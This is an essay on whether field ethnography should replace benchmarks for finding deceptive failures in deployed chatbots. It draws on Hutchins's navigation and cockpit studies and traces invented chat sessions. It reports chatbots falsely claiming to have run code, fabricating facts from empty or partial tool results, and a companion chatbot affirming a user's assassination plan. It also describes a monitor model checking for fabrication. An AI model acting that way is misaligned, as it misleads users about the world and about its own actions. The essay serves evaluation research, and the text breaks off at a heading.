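# Field Ethnography or Benchmarks for Finding Deceptive Failures in Deployed Chatbots

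## The question and the argument for replacing benchmarks

Chatbot developers, and the researchers who check their work, mostly use benchmarks to look for faults. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the replies, and no real user takes part. In ethnography, a method from anthropology, a researcher spends a long time where people live or work and records what they do. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Edwin Hutchins (1995) used ethnography to study navigation teams on US Navy ships and concluded that thinking is distributed across people and instruments.

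If that also holds for a person working with a chatbot, testing the model alone may test the wrong thing. Should close observation of real use then replace benchmarks for finding deceptive failures in chatbots that people already use? A deceptive failure is an output that leads, or is likely to lead, a user to a false belief about the world or about the system's actions, knowledge or abilities, whether or not anyone intended it.

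Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the monthly payment on a $240,000 loan over 25 years, at 5.4% annual interest charged monthly. The chatbot answers $1,463.20 and says it got the figure by running a short Python program. It ran no program, and the correct payment is $1,459.51. This example is invented, but real models have claimed to run code when they hadn't.

The user could have found the error by redoing the calculation in a spreadsheet, but people often ask a chatbot precisely to avoid that. Somebody could also have compared the reply with the tool log, which records the tools a chatbot called and what they returned, and found no call. A benchmark of loan problems with an answer key would detect the wrong figure but not the false statement about Python. If the model had happened to give the correct figure, $1,459.51, the reply would have earned full marks despite that statement. A researcher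 sitting beside the user would see the figure go into a household budget and could ask why the user trusted it. Without the log, though, the researcher would find it about as hard as the user to tell that nothing ran.

### Models, chatbots, benchmarks and ethnographers

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for each possible next token, using a very large set of numbers that developers have tuned on huge quantities of writing. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott distinguishes this bare model from the products that companies build around it. The bare model keeps no memory from one pass to the next, and it cannot search the web or run a program. It only produces text, so it can write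 "I ran a program" without having run one.

A deployed chatbot is the product people use. Developers train the model further to hold a conversation, write standing instructions that it receives before the user's first message, and connect it to tools, a memory store, safeguards and an interface. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Trott points out that a model with a calculator will probably do better at arithmetic than one without, so the claim "language models can do arithmetic" is underspecified until someone names the system being credited.

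Assigning blame requires the same care. In the loan example, the model wrote a false sentence, but its instructions may have listed a code tool that an engineer had switched off, and the interface may have given the user no way to tell whether the model had run code or only described running it. Researchers often test a model through its API, the connection meant for programmers, which leaves out much of the consumer product. The title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states the resulting concern.

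An evaluator scores a model on a benchmark by running the model on a set of prompts, marking each reply, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and averaging the marks. A model that passes 870 prompts out of 1,000 scores 87%. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes most benchmarks for generative AI as "single-turn", meaning that each test is one prompt and one reply, with no conversation before or after. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but evaluators often use a second language model to mark freer text. Public leaderboards then rank the models by score.

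Benchmarks are appealing because every model gets the same prompts and rules, a run needs no volunteers, and anyone with the materials can repeat it. They also don't have to be about right answers. Existing ones cover truthfulness, toxic language and resistance to users who try to get round the safeguards. An evaluator could also give a model a broken code tool and score whether the reply admits that the tool failed.

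An ethnographer fixes far less in advance. In the summer of 1984, Hutchins was a civilian scientist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, free to choose his project, and he talked his way onto a ship's navigation bridge. He recorded the crew at work, transcribed the audio, and changed the names. His records could be very detailed. On an earlier visit to another ship, he had logged all 61 engine and helm commands given during 75 minutes of an approach to port.

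His version of the method is now called cognitive ethnography. The researcher follows a piece of information as people represent it, change it and pass it on. The form it takes at one moment in one medium, such as a number in a log or a line on a chart, is called a representational state. In the loan case, the information should pass from the user's question to the typed prompt, then to a tool call, a returned result, a reply and a cell in the budget. The tool call and its result are missing, and a researcher with access to the log would find the gap fairly quickly.

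Hutchins went to sea intending to study the thinking of individuals. After his first period aboard, he saw how important it was that the team shared out the thinking, and he made the team his unit of analysis, the thing whose behaviour a study sets out to explain. Researchers use the term distributed cognition for the view that a system of people and artefacts can carry out thinking. Fieldwork allowed Hutchins to change his mind, but a benchmark's designer has to choose the unit of analysis before running the first prompt. If that choice is wrong, a thousand more prompts of the same kind will not correct it.

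### Five premises

No published author appears to defend the strict claim that ethnography should replace benchmarks in the search for deceptive failures. The argument for it is therefore a reconstruction, assembled from Hutchins's theory and from critics of benchmarks who stop short of the conclusion:

1. User, model and tools together produce the outcomes of chatbot use.
2. Such a system has properties that nobody can read off its parts.
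3. Some deceptive failures are properties of this kind.
4. Only observation of natural use reveals them.
5. A method that misses them should give way to one that finds them.

Few people in AI evaluation would dispute that outcomes depend on both the chatbot and its user. The amount the borrower ends up paying, for example, depends on the reply and on what the borrower does with it. Schwartz and colleagues say benchmarking's biggest weakness is arguably that it neglects how people and AI depend on each other. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings, also criticises one-time tests that leave out a model's interaction with people and other systems.

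The claim about unreadable properties comes almost directly from Hutchins, who writes that groups must have cognitive properties "not predictable" from knowledge of their individual members. Research on human–AI teams offers some support. The position paper *ai evaluation with humans* cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that maximising a model's accuracy alone can make the human–AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict a very complex model. Ranking models by their solo scores therefore may not match ranking the teams they would form.

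Hutchins qualifies this claim by saying that the group's properties depend on how the group is organised. On this view, knowing the members is not enough to infer those properties, but it might be if we also know how the group is organised. Tests of the parts would then still be very useful.

The nearest published argument for the step to deception is in *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025). Osler uses distributed cognition to argue that some false beliefs belong to the process linking user and chatbot. This can happen in two ways. In the simpler one, the chatbot introduces an error and the user builds it into their own remembering or planning. The user can also bring a false belief that the chatbot affirms and elaborates. Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 spent weeks telling a Replika companion chatbot about a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot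 affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin and assured him that the plan was viable, and he then went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

The Chail case fits the premise better than the loan does. The false sentence about Python is in the reply whether or not anyone believes it, so a tester could find it without a user. A delusion that grows over weeks, as one party supplies the belief and the other encourages it, is harder to find in any single message. But Osler is arguing about where a false belief belongs, not how an investigator would find it. Osler also takes the exchanges from the criminal case against Chail rather than from an ethnographer's observations.

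That already casts doubt on the word "only" in the fourth premise, on which most of the argument depends. Critics come close to endorsing the premise, but saying that static benchmarks miss a failure is much weaker than saying that only natural observation finds it. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) judges static benchmarks "not well suited" to improving our understanding of how safe deployed systems are in the real world, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that some failures may surface only in deployment or over long periods. Schwartz and colleagues also propose field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions under partly controlled conditions. *ChatBench* (2025) turns benchmark questions into conversations between users and a model, so that the same question yields one result for the model alone and another for the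 pair. Both methods involve users without waiting for a failure to occur naturally. Hutchins also went beyond observation, using a computer simulation to explore his hypotheses about communication in groups.

The last premise sounds like common sense until someone asks what else the displaced method was finding.

### Useful, necessary, or a replacement

Three claims are easy to confuse in this debate: that field study is useful, that it is necessary, and that it should replace benchmarks. Let *F* be the set of deceptive failures that field observation finds, and *B* the set that benchmarks find. Field study is useful if *F* contains something worth knowing. It is necessary if *F* contains an important failure that no other method would find. Necessity is much harder to show, because it requires ruling out not only benchmarks but also experiments with users and searches of old conversations.

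Replacing benchmarks would be justified only if almost all of *B* lay inside *F*, or if the failures outside *F* were worth less than the cost of finding them. The first four premises, if true, establish that *F* contains failures missing from *B*. None of the five concerns failures in *B* that are missing from *F*. A wrong loan figure could well be one, if an answer key catches it and an observer who never redid the sum overlooks it. Cost doesn't support replacement either, as Schwartz and colleagues note that ethnography takes more time and money than working with existing data.

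Repairing a failure also requires knowing its source. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) observe in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* that monitoring after release may show that a clinical AI has failed without showing whether the fault lies in the model, in how clinicians interact with it, or in the local workflow. An ethnographer on the ward might well be able to tell the last two apart, but someone has to run the model with nobody else involved to find out whether it would still make the same error.

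Most published critics of benchmarks argue only that other methods are necessary, not that they should replace benchmarks, and often they call for some study of people using AI rather than ethnography in particular. The Brown Data Science Institute (2025) comes closest to arguing for replacement, calling evaluation led by affected communities the most effective way to "escape the vicious cycle of benchmarks". Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases of deployed AI and call for a "paradigm shift" towards measuring what happens to users, but they also write that the field should not abandon benchmarks, which are "necessary but not sufficient" where the consequences are serious. *ai evaluation with humans* keeps standalone tests as the first of three tiers, for cheap screening, and reserves studies with real participants mainly for systems close to release. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*,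 is harsher, arguing that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but cannot identify good ones. Even on that view, benchmarks would still be useful, since filtering out bad systems is close to the purpose of a search for deceptive failures.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2026) draws on anthropology to build better benchmarks, recommending real-world narratives and the involvement of cultural communities. Hutchins's own project on generative AI, announced in Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence* (2024), studies human thinking, as his work on the navigation bridge did. It uses the architecture of generative AI as a model of what goes on inside a person and combines this with the study of what goes on around them.

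## What Hutchins observed on navigation bridges and in cockpits

Hutchins based his case for group thinking largely on one routine job, working out where a ship is. One person usually does this alone, but a team takes over when a Navy ship enters or leaves port, because the job can become too much for one person. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the team on the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. It has up to ten members and usually repeats the whole procedure every three minutes.

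### The fix cycle

Each round starts with a call over the intercom. Two sailors, the pelorus operators, stand on opposite sides of the ship and sight three landmarks the team has already picked. An operator looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows the landmark together with a scale from the gyrocompass, which finds true north without a magnet. The number on the scale is the landmark's bearing, its direction from the ship in degrees clockwise from north, so 090 is east.

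The operator reports the three digits by phone to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets the angle on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, lines it up with the landmark on the chart and draws a line. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise. If the landmark is a lighthouse due east of the ship, the information passes through these representational states:

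| Step | Medium | Form of the information | Who has access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Alidade | The lighthouse lined up in the sight | One pelorus operator |
| Reading | Gyrocompass scale | 090 | The same operator |
| Reporting | Phone circuit | Three spoken digits | Everyone on the circuit |
| Logging | Bearing log | Three written digits | People near the log |
| Plotting | Chart | A line running west from the lighthouse | People near the chart |

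Each job is small. The operator has to find the right lighthouse, read a scale and speak without talking over anyone. The plotter never needs to see the lighthouse. Keller and Bazerman note that no one person is aware of everything going on at any moment.

One bearing can't fix a position. If the lighthouse bears 090, the ship could be anywhere on the line running west from it, which navigators call a line of position. Two lines give a position where they cross, and the team takes a third bearing so that mistakes show up.

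In an invented example, a ship is at the southwest corner of a square with sides of 2,000 yards, and there is a landmark at each of the other corners. The correct bearings are 000 to the northern landmark, 045 to the northeastern one and 090 to the eastern one, but the operator misreads the last as 080. The lines from the northern and eastern landmarks then cross about 350 yards south of the ship. With only those two lines, the plotter would have no reason to suspect an error. The line from the northeastern landmark misses that point, so the three lines form a triangle with sides of roughly 350, 430 and 610 yards. Good bearings give a tiny triangle, so the plotter can see immediately that something is wrong, but not which bearing caused it.

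The check can miss an error that all three bearings share, because a third bearing exposes only disagreement between bearings. For example, if the gyrocompass is off by 5 degrees, the operators correctly read 005, 050 and 095 from a faulty scale. In this layout the three lines still meet at a single point, about 250 yards from the ship, because the ship and the landmarks happen to lie on one circle. Most other layouts would leave a triangle.

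For that kind of error, the team needs other information. It periodically compares its visual fixes with radar and other sources, and it also knows the depth of the water. In the mariners' forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a contributor who recalls US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987 says the description matches what they saw there. The contributor adds that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup.

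### Errors that the finished position hid

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins (1989) examined how often mistakes like the misread 090 happened. They studied teams doing real navigation aboard several ships, and also navigators working alone. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded both audio and video on another. Every team did its job satisfactorily, but close examination showed "surprisingly high rates of error". The teams themselves detected and corrected virtually all of these errors.

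Anybody who had looked only at the finished positions would have missed this. Suppose two teams each took 1,000 bearings. If one made 50 errors and corrected 49, while the other made one error and didn't correct it, each would finish with one bad bearing. But the first team depends heavily on its corrections. If it got so busy that it caught only half of its errors, 25 bad bearings would reach the chart.

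Those numbers are made up. Seifert and Hutchins give no error counts in *Learning from Error*, so a reader can't work out an error rate per fix or tell whether one ship did better than another. The finding that teams corrected many errors is fairly safe, since the recordings show the corrections. The claim that they corrected "virtually all" of them is less safe, because the researchers could count an error only if they or somebody on the team noticed it. If a misreading fooled everyone, the researchers would have recorded it as a normal bearing.

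Seifert and Hutchins identify four conditions for detecting an error. The person needs *access* to the faulty action or some sign of it. They need *knowledge* of the process, or at least an expectation about the result, to compare it with. They must be paying *attention*. They also need a *perspective* from which the discrepancy is noticeable, since people with different jobs notice different things.

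On the ships, access and knowledge tended to go together because novices started with the simplest jobs, gathering the readings, and moved on to the jobs that processed them. A plotter who received a strange bearing had therefore already done the bearing taker's job and knew how such readings go wrong. Few chatbot users have similar experience of the chatbot's job. Seifert and Hutchins say the ships' arrangement was apparently unintended and that other systems need not have it.

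One of their examples shows why the knowledge matters. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, somebody asked a novice how far west the ship should go if it had to be back at 1600. The novice measured four hours of travel from the harbour and marked a spot far to the west. A more experienced quartermaster, a sailor who specialises in navigation, objected that the ship couldn't go that far and still be back by 1600.

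In an invented example, a ship makes 10 knots and is 12 nautical miles out. The novice's mark would be 40 miles out, so the ship would reach it at 14:48 and get home at 18:48. The right method sets aside the 1.2 hours needed to return from the present position, which leaves 2.8 hours. The ship can go west for half of that time, so it should turn round after another 14 miles.

The novice's procedure correctly answered a different question, which was how far from harbour a ship can be and still get back in four hours. To see that, the quartermaster had to reconstruct the novice's reasoning. An answer key would have shown only that the result was wrong. But errors weren't always explained on the bridge either. Seifert and Hutchins report that when the bridge was busy, feedback was sometimes just a complaint or an order to do better, because the person who caught the error had their own job to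 do.

Many errors were caught because people were watching or overhearing their neighbours' work, but attention was the scarcest resource. Under a heavy workload, a team may make more errors and have less attention to spare for catching them. Some ships dealt with this by appointing an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the others do the calculations but did none of them. The drawback is that an evaluator who joined in might prevent some errors.

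The teams did worst on perspective. Pelorus operators often acted as "meter readers", passing on three digits without thinking of them as a direction. An operator who is looking east but reports 270, which is west, could in principle catch the mistake immediately, but an operator who thinks only of the digits will pass it on to the plotter. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing operators the full circle of directions instead of the partial scale they had.

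Other work suggests that frequent error followed by correction isn't unique to ships. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes earlier research in which people relatively often misread cockpit instruments or operated the wrong control, particularly when they were busy, but pilots often caught the mistake before it did any harm. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* says that teams have a wider range of cues and expertise than any individual, but that they can also fail to detect problems.

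These observations fit the modest version of Hutchins's claim about group properties, that a group's performance depends on how it is organised. Someone who knew only how often each sailor misread a scale couldn't predict how accurate the finished positions would be. The four conditions roughly cover what else they would need to know.

### The day the gyrocompass failed

The normal fix cycle relies on the gyrocompass for bearings measured from true north. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) examines what happened when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass while a large ship was entering harbour.

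The sailors could still measure angles. On the vessel described in *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, for example, an outer ring on the compass stand gave relative bearings, which are angles measured from the ship's bow and not from north. To turn one of those into a line on the chart, somebody has to add the direction in which the ship is pointing. With the gyrocompass gone, that direction has to come from a magnetic compass, which needs two corrections. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own metal and equipment, and variation is the angle between magnetic and true north at that place. (Some newer compasses make both corrections themselves, according to *Compasses*, a chapter on marine instruments.) So the team now had a sum to do for every landmark:

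relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation = true bearing

Suppose a landmark is 120 degrees clockwise from the bow, the compass heading is 325, the deviation is 2 degrees west and the variation is 14 degrees east. Westerly corrections count as negative, so the sum is 120 + 325 − 2 + 14 = 457. Subtracting the 360 degrees of a full circle leaves a true bearing of 097.

This isn't hard, but the team has to do it repeatedly for three landmarks, on a moving ship close to land. Doing the three sums separately takes nine additions. If the ship holds its heading, the last three terms are the same for every landmark, so the team could combine them once (two additions) and then add each relative bearing (three more), which takes five in total. One person might do all the arithmetic, or one might work out the heading while another adds the relative bearings.

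Hutchins found that the team went through a "rather chaotic search" for ways to do the calculation and share it out, and then settled into a stable arrangement. In retrospect, it seemed to be the kind of solution one would hope a designer could produce, but nobody had designed all of it. The team members thought some parts through deliberately, while the division of labour arose as individuals adapted to what they saw as the demands of their own jobs. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

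The mechanism could be quite ordinary. For example, a recorder who gets tired of waiting for the plotter might start adding the first two numbers. The plotter would then receive a partial sum and add only what is missing. After a few rounds they would have a division of labour that neither had proposed and that neither could necessarily describe. This example is an illustration, not Hutchins's record of who did what. On this reading, "the organisation discovered it" means that people were following the pattern before anyone had described it.

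The new arrangement would also have changed which errors were easy to catch. An error in one relative bearing affects only one line and tends to enlarge the triangle. But the shortcut that reduces nine additions to five uses the same combined heading for every bearing in the round. An error in that heading affects all three lines by the same amount, as a faulty gyrocompass would, and in an unlucky layout the triangle stays small.

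The episode supports the case for field study because Hutchins could watch a division of labour emerge. A researcher planning an experiment on team arithmetic would have had to decide beforehand who did which part, or at least which divisions of labour to look for. But the evidence is weakened by coming from a single breakdown. Hutchins couldn't send a second crew into the same harbour with the same failure to see whether they would settle on the same arrangement.

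### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In the late 1980s Hutchins moved his fieldwork from ships to airliners. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, he follows one small task from start to finish. An airliner has to slow down to land, but a wing shaped for fast flight can't hold the plane up at low speed, so the pilots enlarge the wing by extending panels called slats and flaps. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. The crew therefore needs several of these speeds ready at a busy time, and getting them wrong can be fatal.

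In the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 that Hutchins describes, the crew prepares its approach and landing speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while things are still fairly quiet. The pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display and finds the card for that weight in a booklet of speed cards. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the slats out and the flaps at 15 degrees. It gives a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The same pilot posts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Both pilots then mark those speeds by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rims of their airspeed dials.

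From then on they hardly need the numbers. As the plane slows, the needle on the dial moves towards a bug, and the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting. During the final approach the crew runs through a checklist that includes the bugs. Each pilot compares their own bugs with the other pilot's and with the card, and they confirm aloud that the bugs are "set and cross-checked".

The cross-check catches a misplaced bug but not the wrong card. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight, both dials will match the card and each other, and every speed will be wrong, much as the three bearings can agree when the compass is off. Hutchins points out that the crew can also catch this error. Each card has its weight printed on it, and the crew usually posts it a few inches below the display of the plane's actual weight, so anyone who glances from one to the other can see a mismatch.

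A psychologist studying how a person remembers something has to infer what is going on inside their head. Hutchins treats the whole cockpit as the system that remembers, which makes much of the memory observable. The card, the bugs, the spoken numbers and the position of the flap handle all represent the speeds or decisions about them, and a researcher can film them. Hutchins says one can learn a good deal about how such a system works without saying anything about the processes inside the pilots.

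The claim holds up reasonably well for the bugs, since a camera can record their positions, but interpreting those positions requires training. No label on the dial marks the regions between the bugs, which stand for flap settings only to somebody who has learned to see them that way. Hutchins could read the dial because he had a commercial pilot's certificate and had completed training courses on three types of airliner. He does not claim to see everything. The pilots may also remember the speeds in the ordinary way, and he says that without further evidence nobody can know how good those memories are or how long they last.

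One detail of the study would be hard to find without watching pilots closely. The dial has another bug, an orange one called the salmon bug, which marks the target speed on the final approach. The pilot who isn't flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. A pilot can do this without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug happens to be about ten knots wide on that part of the dial, so it's enough to check whether the needle is pointing at any part of the bug. An engineer who had written the specifications for a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that they don't state the width of the base. The engineers had drawn it to be easy to find without hiding too many of the marks on the dial.

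The paper is better evidence of what the equipment lets crews do than of how often they do it. Hutchins presents a "somewhat stylized account", based on an airline's manual, because transcripts of real flights would overwhelm readers who don't fly. He reports that he never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, but he doesn't report how often crews made the optional comparison of weights or how often a cross-check revealed a discrepancy.

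### Cognitive ethnography as a procedure

In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe the approach in general terms for researchers who study how people use computers. They stress that cognitive ethnography is a collection of techniques, which can include interviews, surveys, taking part in the work and making recordings, depending on the setting and the question. Their account and Hutchins's own work on ships and planes, taken together, do show a recognisable sequence.

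Fieldwork begins with access, and Hutchins's Navy job gave him unusually good access. Before he moved to the bridge, he studied radar navigation and steam propulsion. Hutchins recalls in *Navigating US Navy Ships* that this work kept him in dark interior spaces. For the cockpit study, he made more than 100 flights as an observer, on older and newer aircraft, with American and foreign airlines. Hollan and colleagues add that a researcher has to build rapport with the people being studied, a skill that cognitive science courses don't normally teach.

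The researcher also has to know the work. Hutchins had navigated racing yachts before he studied navigators. Hollan and colleagues say there is "no substitute for technical expertise" in the field under study, because a researcher can't follow how people use the structure around them without knowing what that structure is. This is probably the most demanding requirement for anyone looking for errors, since an observer on the bridge who didn't know that 270 is west would have heard nothing wrong.

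The researcher next records the work on audio and video. Hollan and colleagues call their version of ethnography event-centred, meaning that it studies what people do with their knowledge during particular events as well as what they know. Recordings matter because a number spoken on the bridge is gone in a second, and three people may be talking at once. The researcher transcribes the recordings and can then go back over a short stretch many times.

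The main analytical step is to trace representational states. At each point the researcher asks what form the information has, what medium holds it, who can see or hear it, and what somebody does to move it on. The table for the lighthouse is a very simple trace, and a fuller one would include the times, the exact words and the moments when someone looked up or hesitated. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed *Cognition in the Wild* alongside Keller and Bazerman, thought this was central to the book. In his reading, it makes good sense to watch how the plotter combines reported bearings, instructions on the chart and the captain's orders into one line on paper, but no sense to ask what is in the plotter's mind.

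Tracing also shows how people use things in ways no designer planned. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots routinely display the test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is under way. They claim that only observation can discover such facts. That seems too strong, since a pilot might well mention the trick in an interview, but an interviewer would have to be lucky, because a pilot may not think such a routine habit is worth mentioning.

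### Simulators, models and experiments

Hutchins still used controlled methods. His account of the cockpit draws on real flights and on video and audio recordings of crews in high-fidelity simulators. A simulator lets a researcher repeat a landing approach with another crew, or add a fault that would be too dangerous to introduce in the air.

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins simulated group communication on a computer using communities of connectionist networks, which are simple programs loosely modelled on nerve cells. He found, to his surprise, that more communication is not always better. He could hardly have tested that on a working bridge, because varying the amount of communication would have meant interfering with the navigation of a warship.

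Hutchins also compared the Navy's methods with those of traditional Micronesian navigators, who find their way between islands without charts or instruments like the Navy's. He argued that both solve the same basic problem but represent it differently. The comparison helps separate what navigation requires from what the US Navy happens to do, though it isn't an experiment.

Hollan and colleagues acknowledge that fieldwork can't settle some questions. Experienced navigators often say they feel a bearing as a direction relative to their own body. A navigator facing northeast, for example, may say that 135 degrees feels like it is to their right. Some of the errors that navigators caught on the ships seemed to involve this feeling. Hollan and colleagues write that it is "not possible to know from observation alone" whether the feeling led navigators to the errors or merely accompanied some other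 process, and they propose an experiment with expert navigators.

They call such studies "ethnographically natural" experiments. The researcher varies something that fieldwork has already shown to matter, so the fieldwork supplies the question and the experiment narrows down the answer. Most of the experiments they mention were still plans in 2000, and they say that nobody had yet applied the entire programme to a single problem. But Hutchins, who founded the method, wanted more controlled study to go with his fieldwork, and his reasons were not specific to ships.

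### Button's objection

Everything so far describes the bridge and the cockpit in the language of cognitive science, in which the team "computes" and the cockpit "remembers". In a 1997 review of Hutchins, Graham Button, then at Xerox's research centre in Cambridge, questioned what that language adds. He greatly admired the descriptions and doubted that someone who couldn't navigate could have written them. But he thought the book was really two books, an excellent ethnography of navigation and a campaign to extend cognitive science to social life. He argued that the ethnography's description of the navigators' work would be just as convincing without the cognitive account.

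Button points out that sociologists had long been asking how people with different duties coordinate their work, and already had several answers. Calling the team's social organisation a "computational architecture" borrows terms from a theory of mind that he considers mistaken. The navigators don't use those terms either. Button worries that the terms are detached from the work and don't explain it.

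Without any mention of cognition, the account of the fix cycle still describes how sailors sight landmarks, report digits and draw lines, and how the third line exposes a bad bearing. So Button seems to be right, as far as the plain description goes.

In the cockpit, speed bugs let a pilot see whether a needle is near a marker, which is much easier than remembering a number and comparing it with a reading. Hutchins says other researchers were mistaken to call the bugs memory aids, because they do nothing to improve a pilot's memory. A designer who accepted that description could replace them with anything that kept the numbers available, such as a list on a screen, but a list would be a poor replacement if the bugs work by turning arithmetic into a judgement about position.

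Newer cockpits replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip of numbers, known as an airspeed tape. According to Hollan and colleagues, this inadvertently removed features that pilots relied on. The tape shows the speed, which is the instrument's obvious purpose, but pilots rarely thought of their speed as a number. They used the dial's layout to see where they were in relation to the speeds that mattered. The designers of the Boeing 737-700 went back to a picture of the old dial on a digital screen. Hollan and colleagues argue that the designers lacked a way to describe the dial's useful features abstractly enough to carry them over to a different kind of display. They designed their own tape, which was meant to preserve those features.

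This argument is good but incomplete. Hollan and colleagues report no trial in which pilots did better with the new tape, and they list eye-movement studies of the alternatives as future work. Button could also reply that "pilots judge their speed by where the needle is" is plain English and would have warned the designers just as well. Hutchins's vocabulary may have helped him notice what the pilots were doing, which would be a real benefit, but he may not have needed it to report what he noticed.

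This dispute matters less for finding errors than it might seem, because Seifert and Hutchins could have reported their findings about errors without using the word "cognition". Even if Button is right that a navigation team "thinks" only as a figure of speech, the sailors still made many mistakes that never reached the final position, and whether a mistake was caught still depended on who could hear it, what they knew and how busy they were.

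## How far a chatbot, its tools and its user resemble a navigation team

On the bridge, Hutchins could follow a bearing from the sight to the chart and work out who might notice a mistake at each step. The argument for replacing benchmarks depends on two assumptions, that a chatbot, its tools and its user also produce outcomes together, and that nobody can infer the properties of such a system from its parts. Tracing a chat session the same way is a good test of both.

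### One session, traced like a bearing

In an invented session, a student asks a chatbot whether Boston has any marine biology internships this summer. The chatbot queries a job-listings service and replies that there are none at the moment, so the student takes a job in a shop.

In fact there were several. The service sorts its listings by type and doesn't recognise "internship" as one. Instead of reporting an error, it returns an empty list with status 200, the standard web code for a successful request. The student is made up, but *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of live services that AI systems use as tools, lists a real service with this fault, which accepts "fellowship" and "temporary" as job types but not "internship".

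| Step | Form of the information | How it can go wrong | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A typed sentence | The student leaves out a detail or assumes something false | Everything |
| Search call | Job type "internship", city "Boston" | The model picks a term the service doesn't know | Perhaps a note that a search took place |
| Result | Status 200 and an empty list | The service hides an error or returns only some of the data | Often nothing |
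| Summary | "There are no marine biology internships in Boston at the moment" | The model turns an empty list into a fact about Boston | Everything |
| Decision | An accepted job offer | The student assumes the search was thorough | Everything |

The service and the model each introduced an error. The service returned an empty list for a term it did not recognize, and the model turned that list into a claim about Boston. "My search returned nothing" would have been true and might have prompted the student to try another word.

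The boundary of this system is unclear. Trott asks whether a chatbot with a search engine includes the whole web, and suggests counting only what takes part in a given operation. In this session, those parts are the student, the model, the search call and the listings service. Changing any of them could have changed the outcome, so the first premise holds here, though in a fairly ordinary sense.

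Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often chatbots misreport what their tools return. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it could answer only by calling a tool, and rigged every tool to return nothing usable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value the result didn't support (including reading missing data as "none"), or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason. Under typical instructions, 14.10% of the replies to 688 questions were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported success and replaced the value with "REDACTED". For empty results like the student's, the rate was 8.1%, or 7 replies out of 86.

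Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models in 2,100 runs of multi-step tasks with faulty tools in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. In one, the model gave a company's total revenue as $32,000 when it was $48,750, because it had received and added up only half of the rows. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and most ended with an honest report of failure.

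Most of these models are small or old, so the rates may not hold for current products. A model's success rate is also a poor guide to how it fails, which matters more for the second premise. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the right answer about equally often in the faulty runs (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%. Someone who had tested both only with working tools could not have predicted this difference. But neither benchmark involved a user. The researchers found the problem by connecting a model to a tool that failed in a known way, so at least some properties of the combined system can be found without observing natural use.

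### The student as error checker

Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions for catching an error are access, knowledge, attention and perspective. The student largely lacks the first three. The tool log would show the search term and the empty list, but many users never see a log. A student who did see it would still need to know that this service files internships under another name, and few students have ever written a query for a listings service. The student is also unlikely to pay close attention, having probably asked the chatbot to avoid spending an evening on the search.

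The user's perspective is more promising. A student who knows that the local aquarium takes interns every summer will doubt the answer immediately. Osler similarly points out that a chatbot doesn't know a user's mother or what the user did that day. Users are therefore well placed to catch mistakes about their own lives, but not mistakes about a subject they asked about because they knew nothing of it.

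Software can also provide a second perspective. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model monitor the one doing the task, much like the evaluator on some Navy ships. An early version judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones. The improved version used ordinary code to compare the answer with what the tools had returned, and also intervened during the task. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. A second opinion seems much more useful when the checker can consult the evidence. But this monitor might well have approved the student's summary, because "there are none" is consistent with an empty list.

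### Where the comparison breaks down

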